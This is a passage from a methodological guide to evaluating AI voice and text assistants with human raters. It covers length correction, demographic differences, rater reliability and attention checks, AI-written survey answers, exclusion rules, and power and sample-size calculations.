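| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 |

Gosai and colleagues fixed Qwen 3 Omni's rating at 1000, so the other models' ratings all rose when Qwen lost ground to them. Qwen lost ground mainly because its replies were long. Gemini's replies were nearly as long, so it gained the least. GPT-4o Audio went from a tie with Gemini to a lead of 27 points, which predicts that raters would prefer it to Gemini about 54% of the time.

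One objection to the correction is that length may be part of quality. A longer reply may contain a useful example or a warning about a risk, and the correction treats these the same as padding. In the length comparison by Smith and colleagues, people who chose the longer reply often gave reasons such as "detailed", while those who chose the shorter one used words such as "simple" and "direct". These reasons describe what people wanted from the reply, so it is hard to dismiss their preferences about length entirely as bias. Scale AI also acknowledges that its correction may leave out other factors that affect both style and preference.

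The uncorrected ranking shows which model's replies people actually chose. The corrected ranking estimates which they would have chosen if the replies had been equally long and similarly formatted. Voice Showdown publishes both. The corrected ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length of replies, but it is only an estimate, and a model may leave out something important when told to be brief. It is more reliable to give both models the same length instruction and run the comparison again.

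### What a preference share cannot show

The share of callers who prefer one assistant to another doesn't show how good either one is or how strong the preference is. If 80% prefer assistant A to assistant B, A may be excellent, or both may be failing to book appointments while A apologises more politely. A slight improvement that everyone notices can be preferred by 90% of users, while a large improvement that only half of users care about may be preferred by 75%, if the other half choose at random.

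Voice Showdown lets users choose "both good" or "both bad", but its ranking counts either answer as a tie. A team using these options should report them separately, because it needs to know whether users liked or disliked both assistants before deciding to release either one.

Scores show how well each assistant did, which the preference share does not. OpenAI's test seems to have collected them too. *GPT-Live review* (Indriawan, 2026), published on the site of a company that sells customer-service AI, lists average ratings out of 7. GPT-Live-1 scored 5.19 for pleasantness and 4.96 for conversational flow, while the old voice mode scored 3.82 and 3.80. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, the old mode was slightly below the midpoint on both. GPT-Live-1 was clearly better, but its scores still left room for improvement, which the 75.7% could not show.

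### When each design fits

| Situation | Design |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two assistants for release | Two full conversations, then a choice |
| Testing many assistants, or checking whether one is good enough | One conversation, then a score |
| Finding differences that show up in single replies | A choice at each turn |
| Comparing with an assistant that is no longer available | Third-party choice between recordings |

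Having each person talk with both assistants need not cost more overall. At the voice study's pay rates, $3,000 pays for 1,000 single ten-minute conversations, or 500 with each of two assistants. The same money pays 545 people to talk with both assistants for ten minutes each. The bigger drawback is that participants need more patience, since the session takes more than 20 minutes.

For a release decision, a team can collect both scores and a choice. Each participant talks with the two assistants in random order, scores each one right after talking with it, and then says which was better, with "both good" and "both bad" among the options. Because the order is random and participants score the first assistant before trying the second, the scores from the first conversations form a complete single-assistant study. If those scores barely differ between the assistants but most participants choose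 the same one at the end, people probably notice the difference mainly when they can compare.

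## Recruiting participants and checking their answers

The ranking in the voice study comes from native English speakers in the United States and may not hold for other speakers. One assistant may understand American, Scottish and Nigerian accents equally well, while another has trouble with the Scottish and Nigerian ones. Other languages could change the order even more. For example, participants who speak only English to an assistant would not notice that GPT Realtime 1.5 sometimes replies in English when spoken to in another language.

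### How preferences differ between groups

Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, set up their text study, HUMAINE, partly to measure such differences. They recruited people in the UK and the US by age, ethnicity and politics, in 22 groups. They then compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank among the 28 models:

| People grouped by | Average shift in a model's rank |
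|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

Some of this is chance, because each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, and models with similar scores can easily swap places. But chance should have affected all three groupings about equally, so the larger shift for age is probably real.

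Older people also chose "tie" more often. The share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest on the overall verdict, and from 32% to 39% on task performance. A team building an assistant for older people may therefore need more participants to find a difference.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries, with 8,011 text conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random samples of 100 people could barely separate the ten leading models, so some of these shifts will be due to chance. People in different regions may also have asked about different things.

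The PRISM researchers also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. Panels drawn from a single group, such as men, tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole, but non-white people were worse off than with a representative panel. An overall average can hide this difference, so a team should report results for each large group of users as well as the total.

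*HumT DumT* (2025) used the PRISM data to test whether some groups like a human-like tone more than others do. It found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

### Weighting a sample to match a population

If a sample has too few people from one group, researchers can give that group's ratings more weight. They use the same weighted average that combines scenario types, but weight each group by its share of the population.

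Suppose a team wants to know what a clinic's callers would think, and half of them are over 55. Only 20 of the 100 people who rated each assistant are that old. The invented ratings are:

| | Under 55 | 55 and over | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per assistant | 80 | 20 | | |
| Assistant A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.80 | 4.50 |
| Assistant B | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.52 | 4.55 |

Without weights, A leads by 0.28. With each age group counting for half, the two are practically level.

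Weighting makes the result less precise, because the mean depends heavily on 20 people. If ratings vary equally in both groups, the weighted sample of 100 has the same standard error as a sample of 64 recruited in the right proportions. It is better to recruit enough older people in the first place. Petrova and colleagues recruited groups of similar size and then weighted the results to match the census. For a product, the right target is usually its expected users, who may differ greatly from the general population.

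Weighting can't correct for a group with no participants. The voice study has no ratings from non-native speakers, so no calculation can show how they would have ranked the seven assistants. Weighting also assumes that the participants in each group resemble the members of that group who didn't take part. Older people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than most clinic callers of their age.

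### What third-party raters can judge

Researchers also have to decide whether to collect ratings from participants or from third-party raters. Only the participant knows whether a suggestion was welcome, but several third-party raters can judge the same conversation, so researchers can measure how consistent their ratings are.

Müller and colleagues collected 1,053 sets of ratings for their 200 film conversations, about five per conversation. Reliability was lower for one rater than for the average of five:

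| Quality | One rater | Average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Explanation of suggestions | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

By the guideline they used, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate. Fifteen of the 18 qualities fell in that range, and none was higher. A standard formula shows how many raters would be enough. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

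reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Reaching 0.75 would take seven raters per conversation for accuracy and 22 for humanness.

(A simpler model in the same study put reliability at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues blame differences in how strict the raters were. But the figures above also count strictness as noise, so a problem in fitting the simpler model seems more likely.)

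The low agreement on humanness may not apply to AI assistants. All the conversations were between two people, so there was little real variation in humanness for raters to detect. Raters might agree much better on a mixture of robotic and natural assistants.

Agreement among third-party raters doesn't mean that they agree with the participant. The two researchers in the Alexa Prize study agreed well with each other but often disagreed with the customers' ratings. The participant is the better judge of whether the conversation was satisfying. Third-party raters are most useful for things a participant can't easily check, such as whether the assistant contradicted itself or got a fact wrong.

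### Checking that people pay attention

Paid raters can earn money faster by clicking without listening. Kim (2026) guarded against this in *DiffuPlex* when testing a faster version of a voice model. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, heard recordings in which a user interrupts the assistant, and scored the flow of the conversation from 1 to 5. One of the six recordings in each set had a normal user and a silent assistant. If a rater didn't give it a 1, Kim discarded their whole set and recruited someone else. Raters also had to play every recording to the end before submitting.

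The two checks work better together. Someone could satisfy the playback rule with the sound off, but then wouldn't know which assistant was silent. A person who clicks at random on a five-point scale still has a 20% chance of giving the silent assistant a 1. In a separate test of speech quality, Kim required raters to give a 1 to both a silent recording and a known bad example, which reduces the chance of passing by random clicking to 4%. Raters in that test also heard sample recordings that deserved ratings of about 5, 3 and 1.

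Someone who gives everything a 1 would pass all these checks. The instructions mentioned the silent recording, so that check catches people who don't read the instructions or listen to the recordings, but not those who listen and then judge carelessly. Kim kept 180 sets of conversation ratings from 84 people and 200 sets of speech ratings from 120, but doesn't report how many sets failed the checks.

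Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, built a check into live text conversations. Each person on Mechanical Turk talked with six chatbots in random order and rated each one from 0 to 100 on seven statements. Five were real systems, and the other was deliberately broken, giving random replies from other conversations with some words swapped for unrelated ones. The researchers kept only people who rated the broken chatbot significantly lower than the others, which excludes anyone who gives everything the same score.

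| Round | People | Removed | Minutes per conversation, kept | Minutes per conversation, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free topic, first round | 249 | 76 (31%) | 6.53 | 7.04 |
| Free topic, second round | 248 | 109 (44%) | 6.87 | 7.58 |
| Assigned topic | 248 | 77 (31%) | 6.60 | 6.70 |

The people who failed took slightly longer than those who passed, so a minimum time would have missed most of them. Agreement between raters was close to random among those who failed, but among those who passed, the correlation between two people's scores for the same chatbots was most often 0.6 to 0.7. After the people who failed were removed, the ten chatbots' scores in the two free-topic rounds had a correlation of 0.969.

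The check may also remove people who answered honestly. Someone who thought all six chatbots were very bad would fail it, even though that was a reasonable opinion in 2022.

Studies on Prolific have removed far fewer people. Müller and colleagues removed 7 of 124 people using instructed-answer questions, a nonsensical conversation and a check for unrealistic completion times. In HUMAINE, a language model checked for one-word messages and repeated text, and people had to leave after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of them. These checks were less demanding than the broken chatbot, so the difference in removal rates reflects the checks as well as the platform.

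Researchers can't include a broken assistant when each person has only one conversation, but they can ask about something that happened in it, such as what the assistant suggested for Monday's dinner, and compare the answer with the transcript. They can also require written reasons, as the voice study did. A specific reason such as "it kept changing the hotel dates" can be checked against the transcript, unlike "it was good", which could describe any conversation. But participants can now ask a chatbot to write the reason for them.

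### AI-generated answers

Estimates of how often participants use AI to write their answers vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a survey about drones and recorded typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use in 8% of answers on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group, but could not confirm individual cases. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a similar method with 928 people on Prolific in mid-2025 and found signs of AI or other outside help for about 9%.

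A much larger study found less use of AI. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, matched ChatGPT histories that workers had donated with 712,930 submissions on a research platform. Workers had used ChatGPT in 1% of submissions, and the share hadn't detectably risen in more than three years. 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

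These results are compatible. Guntuku counted submissions to all kinds of study, many of which probably asked for little writing, while the other two covered people who had to write answers. The histories also leave out the use of other chatbots, and heavy users may have been less willing to donate theirs.

Another worry is AI agents that complete a whole study without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than the agents did. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that a chatbot could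 complete surveys undetected, objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people may fail such tests too, so the respondents who failed may not all be agents.

If participants use AI to answer and 9% of ratings therefore have nothing to do with the assistant being rated, a true gap of 0.50 between two assistants shrinks to about 0.46. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.21 times as many participants (1 / 0.91²).

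Text studies are the most vulnerable to AI-written answers, because participants can use a chatbot to write both their messages and the reasons for their ratings. Multiple-choice ratings are vulnerable too. In Guntuku's study, half of the AI-assisted submissions involved questions with a fixed set of answers. Blocking copy and paste works poorly. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

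It is harder for participants to have a chatbot do a live voice conversation for them. They would have to read its words aloud or play synthetic speech into the microphone, and researchers could often hear this in the recording. Cheating will become harder to detect as voice agents improve, and none of these studies tested how well voice conversations prevent it. Participants can still use a chatbot to write their comments after a voice conversation, as they can with any written comments, so it makes sense to ask for a spoken reason instead.

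Prolific refunds twice the cost of any submission its bot check flags. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the refund applies only to studies built with certain survey tools. A team that builds its own voice interface should therefore plan its own checks.

### How exclusions can change the result

Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improved polls but that no single method did so reliably, so removing bad data takes judgment. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, and six of those 44 had kept them without any special treatment.

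An exclusion rule can favour one assistant even if it never mentions either. A common rule removes people who give the same score to every question, on the assumption that they weren't reading. But someone who loved the conversation may honestly give five 6s. In this invented example, 100 people rate each assistant:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| People who give 6 for everything | 20 | 5 |
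| Mean overall rating from the others | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Mean with everyone included | 4.80 | 4.67 |
| Mean after the exclusion | 4.50 | 4.60 |

The rule removes A's biggest fans and puts B ahead.

The safest checks happen before participants talk to an assistant. The result of a microphone test or a question about the instructions can't depend on how well the assistant performs, so excluding people who fail at this stage keeps the groups comparable. Any rule based on the conversation or the ratings can remove different kinds of people for different assistants. If the team uses such a rule, it should report how many people were excluded for each assistant, as it does for excluded task conversations, and give the results with and without them.

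The team needs to write down the exclusion rules, with exact limits, before it sees any ratings, as with the primary dimension and the scenario weights. If the team can choose whether to apply each of four rules, there are 16 possible versions of the data. When two assistants are close, some versions may favour one and some the other. If an unforeseen problem appears, such as a batch of recordings with no sound, someone who doesn't know which assistant was involved should decide what to do.

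### Pay and consent

Researchers can exclude someone's data and still pay them. Kim didn't pay raters who failed the silent-assistant check, and told them so in the instructions. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. Withholding pay gives people a reason to concentrate, but it also penalizes those who make honest mistakes or have faulty headphones. HUMAINE and PRISM both paid £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommends.

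Voice studies need more careful consent than text studies, because a voice can identify someone even after researchers remove the name. The consent form should explain who will hear the recording, which companies will process it, how long the team will keep it and whether anyone will use it to train a model. Permission to publish recordings should be a separate choice, so that people can take part without giving it. The form should also disclose any hidden monitoring. Xu and Malkin, for example, told participants that the study would record what they typed and where they clicked.

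## Standard errors and the number of conversations needed

A team has to work out which rating gaps between assistants could be due to chance. In the voice study by Gan and colleagues, GPT-4o-audio-preview's average overall rating was 0.318 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Each average has a standard error, and so does the gap between them.

### The standard error of a gap

Separate groups of people rated the two assistants, so chance errors in one average are unrelated to those in the other. For independent averages like these, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances. The standard error is the square root of that sum:

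SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The variances add even though we subtract one average from the other, because an error in either average can widen or narrow the gap. For the top two assistants, the standard error of the gap is √(0.091² + 0.111²), or about 0.144. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.318 ± 1.96 × 0.144, or about 0.04 to 0.60.

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, which is about 2.2 here. By convention, a gap is *significant* if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If two assistants were truly equal, chance would produce a significant gap in about 5% of studies, and a z of at least 2.2 in either direction in about 3%.

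Many readers instead check whether the two assistants' confidence intervals overlap. The intervals here, 4.80 to 5.16 and 4.45 to 4.88, overlap slightly, so this check would miss a significant difference. Two intervals separate only when the difference between the means is larger than 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but the difference is already significant when it is larger than 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller. If both standard errors are equal, the intervals don't separate until z reaches 2.77. Equal assistants would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1% of studies.

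Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a significant difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out. If one assistant's average lies inside the other's interval, though, the difference isn't significant.

### Which gaps in the voice study are significant

The same calculation for each pair of neighbours in the overall ranking gives:

| Higher-rated assistant | Next assistant | Gap | Standard error | z |
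|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.318 | 0.144 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 0.155 | 0.165 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-Omni | 0.298 | 0.186 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Voxtral | 0.229 | 0.194 | 1.2 |
| Voxtral | GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 0.297 | 0.200 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | Ultravox | 0.343 | 0.214 | 1.6 |

Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the top two assistants is significant. The gap between the bottom two is slightly larger, but participants disagreed more about those assistants, so its standard error is also larger.

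All pairs of assistants at least two places apart in the ranking differ significantly (z ≥ 2.5). The study therefore supports the broad order, but not most of the differences between adjacent assistants. A developer has good evidence for choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash over Qwen3-Omni, but should probably decide between Gemini and GPT-4o mini on price or speed.

GPT-4o-audio-preview's lead over Gemini is less certain on naturalness, where it is 0.150 with a standard error of 0.170 (z = 0.9). The confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the two may still differ in how natural they sound.

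The evidence is even weaker for tool-calling tasks alone. GPT-4o-audio-preview averaged 4.80 in 44 of these conversations and Gemini averaged 4.43 in 35. The gap of 0.37 is larger than the overall gap, but with so few conversations its standard error is 0.27, which gives a z of 1.4.

### The smallest detectable difference

Before the study, a team can work out how large a gap it is likely to detect. *Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a true gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

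Suppose two assistants have n conversations each and individual ratings have a standard deviation of s for both. The standard error of the gap is then:

SE(gap) = √(s²/n + s²/n) = s × √(2/n)

The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall short about half the time, so power would be only 50%. To raise it to 80%, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8, so:

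smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

In the voice study, s was typically about 1.4 and n about 111, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.53 points. Five of the six gaps between neighbouring assistants in the ranking could therefore be real but undetected. For tool-calling tasks, with about 40 conversations per assistant, it is about 0.9 points.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of conversations needed per assistant, where D is the true gap the team wants to detect:

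n ≈ 15.7 × s² / D²

| True gap | s = 1.0 | s = 1.2 | s = 1.4 | s = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,261 | 3,077 | 4,019 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 566 | 770 | 1,005 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 252 | 342 | 447 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 91 | 124 | 161 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 23 | 31 | 41 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many conversations. At the voice study's rate of $3.00 for a ten-minute conversation and feedback, participant pay would be about $4,600 to detect a gap of 0.2 between two assistants, and about $16,200 to run 770 conversations for each of seven assistants. Raising power from 80% to 90% would require about a third more conversations.

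Testing fewer assistants is often the easiest way to improve power. If Gan and colleagues had split their 776 conversations between two assistants, the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.53. A team with seven candidates could use an automatic benchmark to drop the weakest and spend its budget on the rest.

### Choosing the numbers for the calculation

The standard deviation can come from a pilot or an earlier study with the same rating form. The gap should be the smallest improvement that would change the team's decision. If the team would switch assistants only for an improvement of at least 0.3 points, it should plan to detect a gap of 0.3.

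Some teams estimate the gap from a pilot instead. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes for head-to-head comparisons. In its example, one model gets 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full study needs about 731 votes for 90% power. But the 95% Wilson interval for 28 votes out of 50 runs from 42% to 69%. The full study would need only about 73 votes if the true share were 69%, but more than 6,500 if it were 52%. The interval also extends below 50%, so the other model may be the better one. A pilot of this size is therefore useful mainly for detecting a very large difference.

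Calculating power from the gap observed in the finished study is no better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against it because it only restates the significance test. A result with z = 1.96 will always appear to have had 50% power, whatever the true gap was.

The formula for n assumes a simple comparison of averages. For other analyses, such as an ordinal model, Card and colleagues recommend simulation:

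1. Choose the statistical test that the team will use on the real data.
2. Assume a true difference and a realistic amount of variation, and have a computer generate a set of ratings.
3. Run the test on those ratings.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs with a significant result in the right direction is the power.

They suggest trying a range of assumptions, because nobody knows the true values in advance. For a six-point scale, the simulated participants should give whole numbers from 1 to 6, so that the simulation includes any ceiling effect.

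### How many votes a comparison needs

For head-to-head comparisons, the question is whether the share of people who prefer one assistant differs from 50%. Each vote has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when opinion is nearly even, so the standard error of the share is about 0.5 / √n. If the true share is 0.5 + δ, the number of votes needed for 80% power is:

n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5 / δ)² = 1.96 / δ²

| Share who prefer the better assistant | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
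|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 197 | 263 |
| 65% | 88 | 117 |
| 75% | 32 | 43 |

These numbers exclude ties. If 40% of participants have no preference, detecting a 55% share among the rest takes about 1,310 comparisons rather than 785.

Detecting a large preference takes few votes. About 30 comparisons would have been enough to detect the 75.7% preference for GPT-Live-1 over ChatGPT's old voice mode. But OpenAI would have needed about 740 votes for each model, from separate groups of participants, to show that this share differs from the 69.2% for the mini version.

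Head-to-head comparisons can need more conversations than ratings. If people's opinions of two assistants were unrelated and s were 1.4, a 55% preference would correspond to a gap of about 0.25 points. A rating study would need about 1,000 conversations in total to detect that gap. A head-to-head study would need 1,570, two for each of 785 people, because a vote doesn't record how much better one assistant was.

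In practice, someone who rates one assistant generously will often rate the other generously too. If participants' opinions of the two assistants had a correlation of 0.5, the same gap would produce a 57% preference, and 395 people, or 790 conversations, would be enough. The advantage of comparing two assistants therefore depends on how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between participants.

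Lee also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare text chatbots. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, excluding ties, six were close, with a preference share between 40% and 60%. A typical close pair would need about 506 votes for 90% power. The median pair of all 34 would need only 26, but two versions of the same assistant are more likely to resemble the close pairs.

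Lee proves that if all types of prompt are about equally informative, dividing the votes among them in proportion to use works nearly as well as any other division. Lee also argues that a fixed set of well-chosen prompts makes differences easier to detect, but the evidence for this is mixed. Preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, which uses such a set, than in Chatbot Arena, but the median preference on MT-Bench was slightly weaker and a slightly larger share of its pairs were close. The two sources also compare different sets of models.

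A team can also collect fewer human ratings by having a language model rate every conversation and people rate only some of them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) shows how to choose the numbers of model and human ratings for a target level of power. The better the model's ratings predict the human ones, the fewer human ratings the team needs. With a correlation of 0.6 and a very large number of model ratings, it would need about 64% as many human ratings as it would without the model. This helps most with third-party raters, because participants in a conversation study have to hold the conversations anyway, and asking them for a rating at the end adds little to the cost.

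### The Speech Agent Arena's minimum sample

Artificial Analysis publishes a model's overall result in the Speech Agent Arena once it has appeared in at least 100 comparisons and its 95% confidence interval is no wider than 75 Elo points either side. The two conditions are closer to each other than they look. On the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses, the standard error of a model's strength is at least:

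SE = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of comparisons the model wins. With 100 comparisons and p at 0.5, the standard error of the log-odds of winning is 0.2. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting to Elo gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±68 Elo points.

This is the best case, because it assumes that the opponents' strengths are known exactly. A very strong or weak model also has a wider interval. With fewer than 29 or more than 71 wins out of 100, its interval would exceed the limit of ±75 even in this best case.

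An interval of ±75 allows only rough comparisons. If the errors in two such ratings were independent, the difference between them would have to be about 106 points to be significant. A difference that size predicts that 65% of people would prefer the stronger model.

Most ratings on the leaderboard are more precise than the rule requires. Artificial Analysis lists about 650 to 820 samples for 19 of the 21 models, with intervals of about ±27 to ±30 for nearly all of them. The other two, both Qwen models, have 168 and 186 samples and intervals of ±39 and ±40. Those intervals are surprisingly narrow, since the simple calculation gives at least ±53 and ±50. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the difference, so ±68 should be read as a textbook figure, not a limit observed in the Arena.

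The minimum matters more for the company's overall index of voice models, which uses the rating a model had when it first qualified for publication. The index converts that rating into a score out of 100, the percentage of the time people would be expected to prefer the model to an opponent rated 800. A model that qualified at 900 ± 70 would score 64, but any score from 54 to 73 would be consistent with its votes. This score makes up a quarter of the index, so that range spans nearly five points of the index, and later votes don't narrow it.

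One clear strength of the rule is that it depends on the width of the interval, not on which assistant is ahead. A team that instead tests for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the gap is significant, will find a false difference between equal assistants about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Card and colleagues call the extreme version of this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", because a researcher who keeps collecting data can always reach significance eventually.

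### Why small studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real difference. When it does find one, the reported gap is likely to be too large. Card and colleagues give an example of low power using two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. More than 80% of studies with 100 participants would find a significant preference, compared with only about 30% of studies with 25.

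If 65% of people prefer the better system, a study with 25 participants needs at least 18 of them (72%) to choose it for the result to be significant. Every study of that size that correctly finds a difference will overstate the preference. With 100 participants, 61 votes are enough, so a study can find the difference without overstating it.

The same thing happens with ratings. With 111 conversations per assistant and a standard deviation of 1.4, an observed gap has to be at least 0.37 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.2, only a study that happens to nearly double it can detect it:

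| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

When the true gap is 0.1, about 8% of the significant results from small studies favour the worse assistant.

The significant gap of 0.318 between the top two assistants may also be exaggerated. Their ratings varied less than most, so the threshold for significance was lower for this pair, at 0.28. If the true gap were 0.2, about 29% of studies like this one would produce a significant result, and the gaps in those studies would average 0.37. A team that assumed the true gap was 0.318 would plan a repeat study with about 180 conversations per assistant. If the true gap were 0.2, that study would have only about a 42% chance of detecting it, and the team would need about 450 conversations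 per assistant.

Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons based on Likert ratings from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology. In 69% of the experiments, people rated at most 100 texts. The most common design had three raters per text.

The researchers then simulated that design, using the variation among raters and texts in several large datasets. With the variation found in most of those datasets, three raters and 100 texts had adequate power only to detect differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or one point on a scale from 1 to 6. Even in a dataset with little variation, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale took ten or more ratings per text.

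If researchers mainly published significant results, smaller studies would be expected to report larger differences. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Their analysis shows that many studies were probably too small, but it doesn't show that any particular finding was exaggerated.

Later surveys suggest planning has not improved much. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer computer-written texts. Half of the papers that gave a sample size used 170 samples or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. An earlier survey, cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022),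 found significance tests in 23% of papers on computer-written text. The two surveys covered different papers and used different criteria, so the lower figure doesn't prove practice has worsened.

### Significant differences that don't matter

Statistical significance depends on the number of conversations as well as the size of the gap. With 20,000 conversations per assistant, a study could detect a true gap of 0.04 points. If people's opinions of the two assistants were unrelated, they would prefer the higher-rated one about 51% of the time. Few companies would change assistants for such a small improvement, even if it were statistically significant.

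A gap in average ratings is easier to judge when described as a share of participants changing their scores. For example, the average rises by 0.2 if one participant in five gives a score one point higher and everyone else's score stays the same. The team can then ask whether that improvement is worth the price of the better assistant or the work of switching to it. It should decide on the smallest gap that matters before collecting data.

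Suppose that gap is 0.3 points. The confidence interval then supports different conclusions for different pairs. The last row is an invented study with 840 conversations per assistant:

| Comparison | Gap | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni | 0.77 | 0.44 to 1.10 | A difference that matters |
| GPT-4o-audio-preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.60 | A difference, but perhaps too small to matter |
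| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini | 0.16 | −0.17 to 0.48 | Undecided |
| Two assistants in a larger study | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.15 | No difference that matters |

### When a study finds no difference

Neither gap in the last two comparisons is significant, but only the last comparison is evidence that the assistants are about equally good. As Lee points out, a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Reporting that Gemini and GPT-4o mini "performed equally well" would be wrong, because the data are also consistent with Gemini being nearly half a point better.

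An *equivalence test* can show that any difference between two assistants is too small to matter, although no study can prove that they are exactly equal. The team chooses the largest gap it would ignore, say 0.3, and checks whether the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The test usually uses a 90% interval, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The risk of wrongly declaring the assistants equivalent is then at most about 5%, because the true gap can lie beyond only one of the two limits.

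For Gemini and GPT-4o mini, the 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.43, so they fail the test. If two assistants are truly equal and s is 1.4, a team needs about 373 conversations with each for an 80% chance of passing at a limit of 0.3, and about 840 at a limit of 0.2. The team needs more if there is a small true gap.

A team that wants to switch to a cheaper assistant only has to rule out a serious loss, since it doesn't mind if the cheaper one is better. GPT-4o mini doesn't pass this test either, because its average could be as much as 0.43 below Gemini's. If the two were truly equal, about 270 conversations with each would give the team an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.3 points.

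## When the simple standard error understates the uncertainty

The formula s/√n assumes that ratings are independent. The voice study by Gan and colleagues nearly meets this assumption, because 776 people each rated one conversation. Many other studies collect several ratings from each person or reuse a small set of scenarios. In those studies, the formula usually gives a standard error that is too small, which makes chance differences look real.

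### Several ratings from one person

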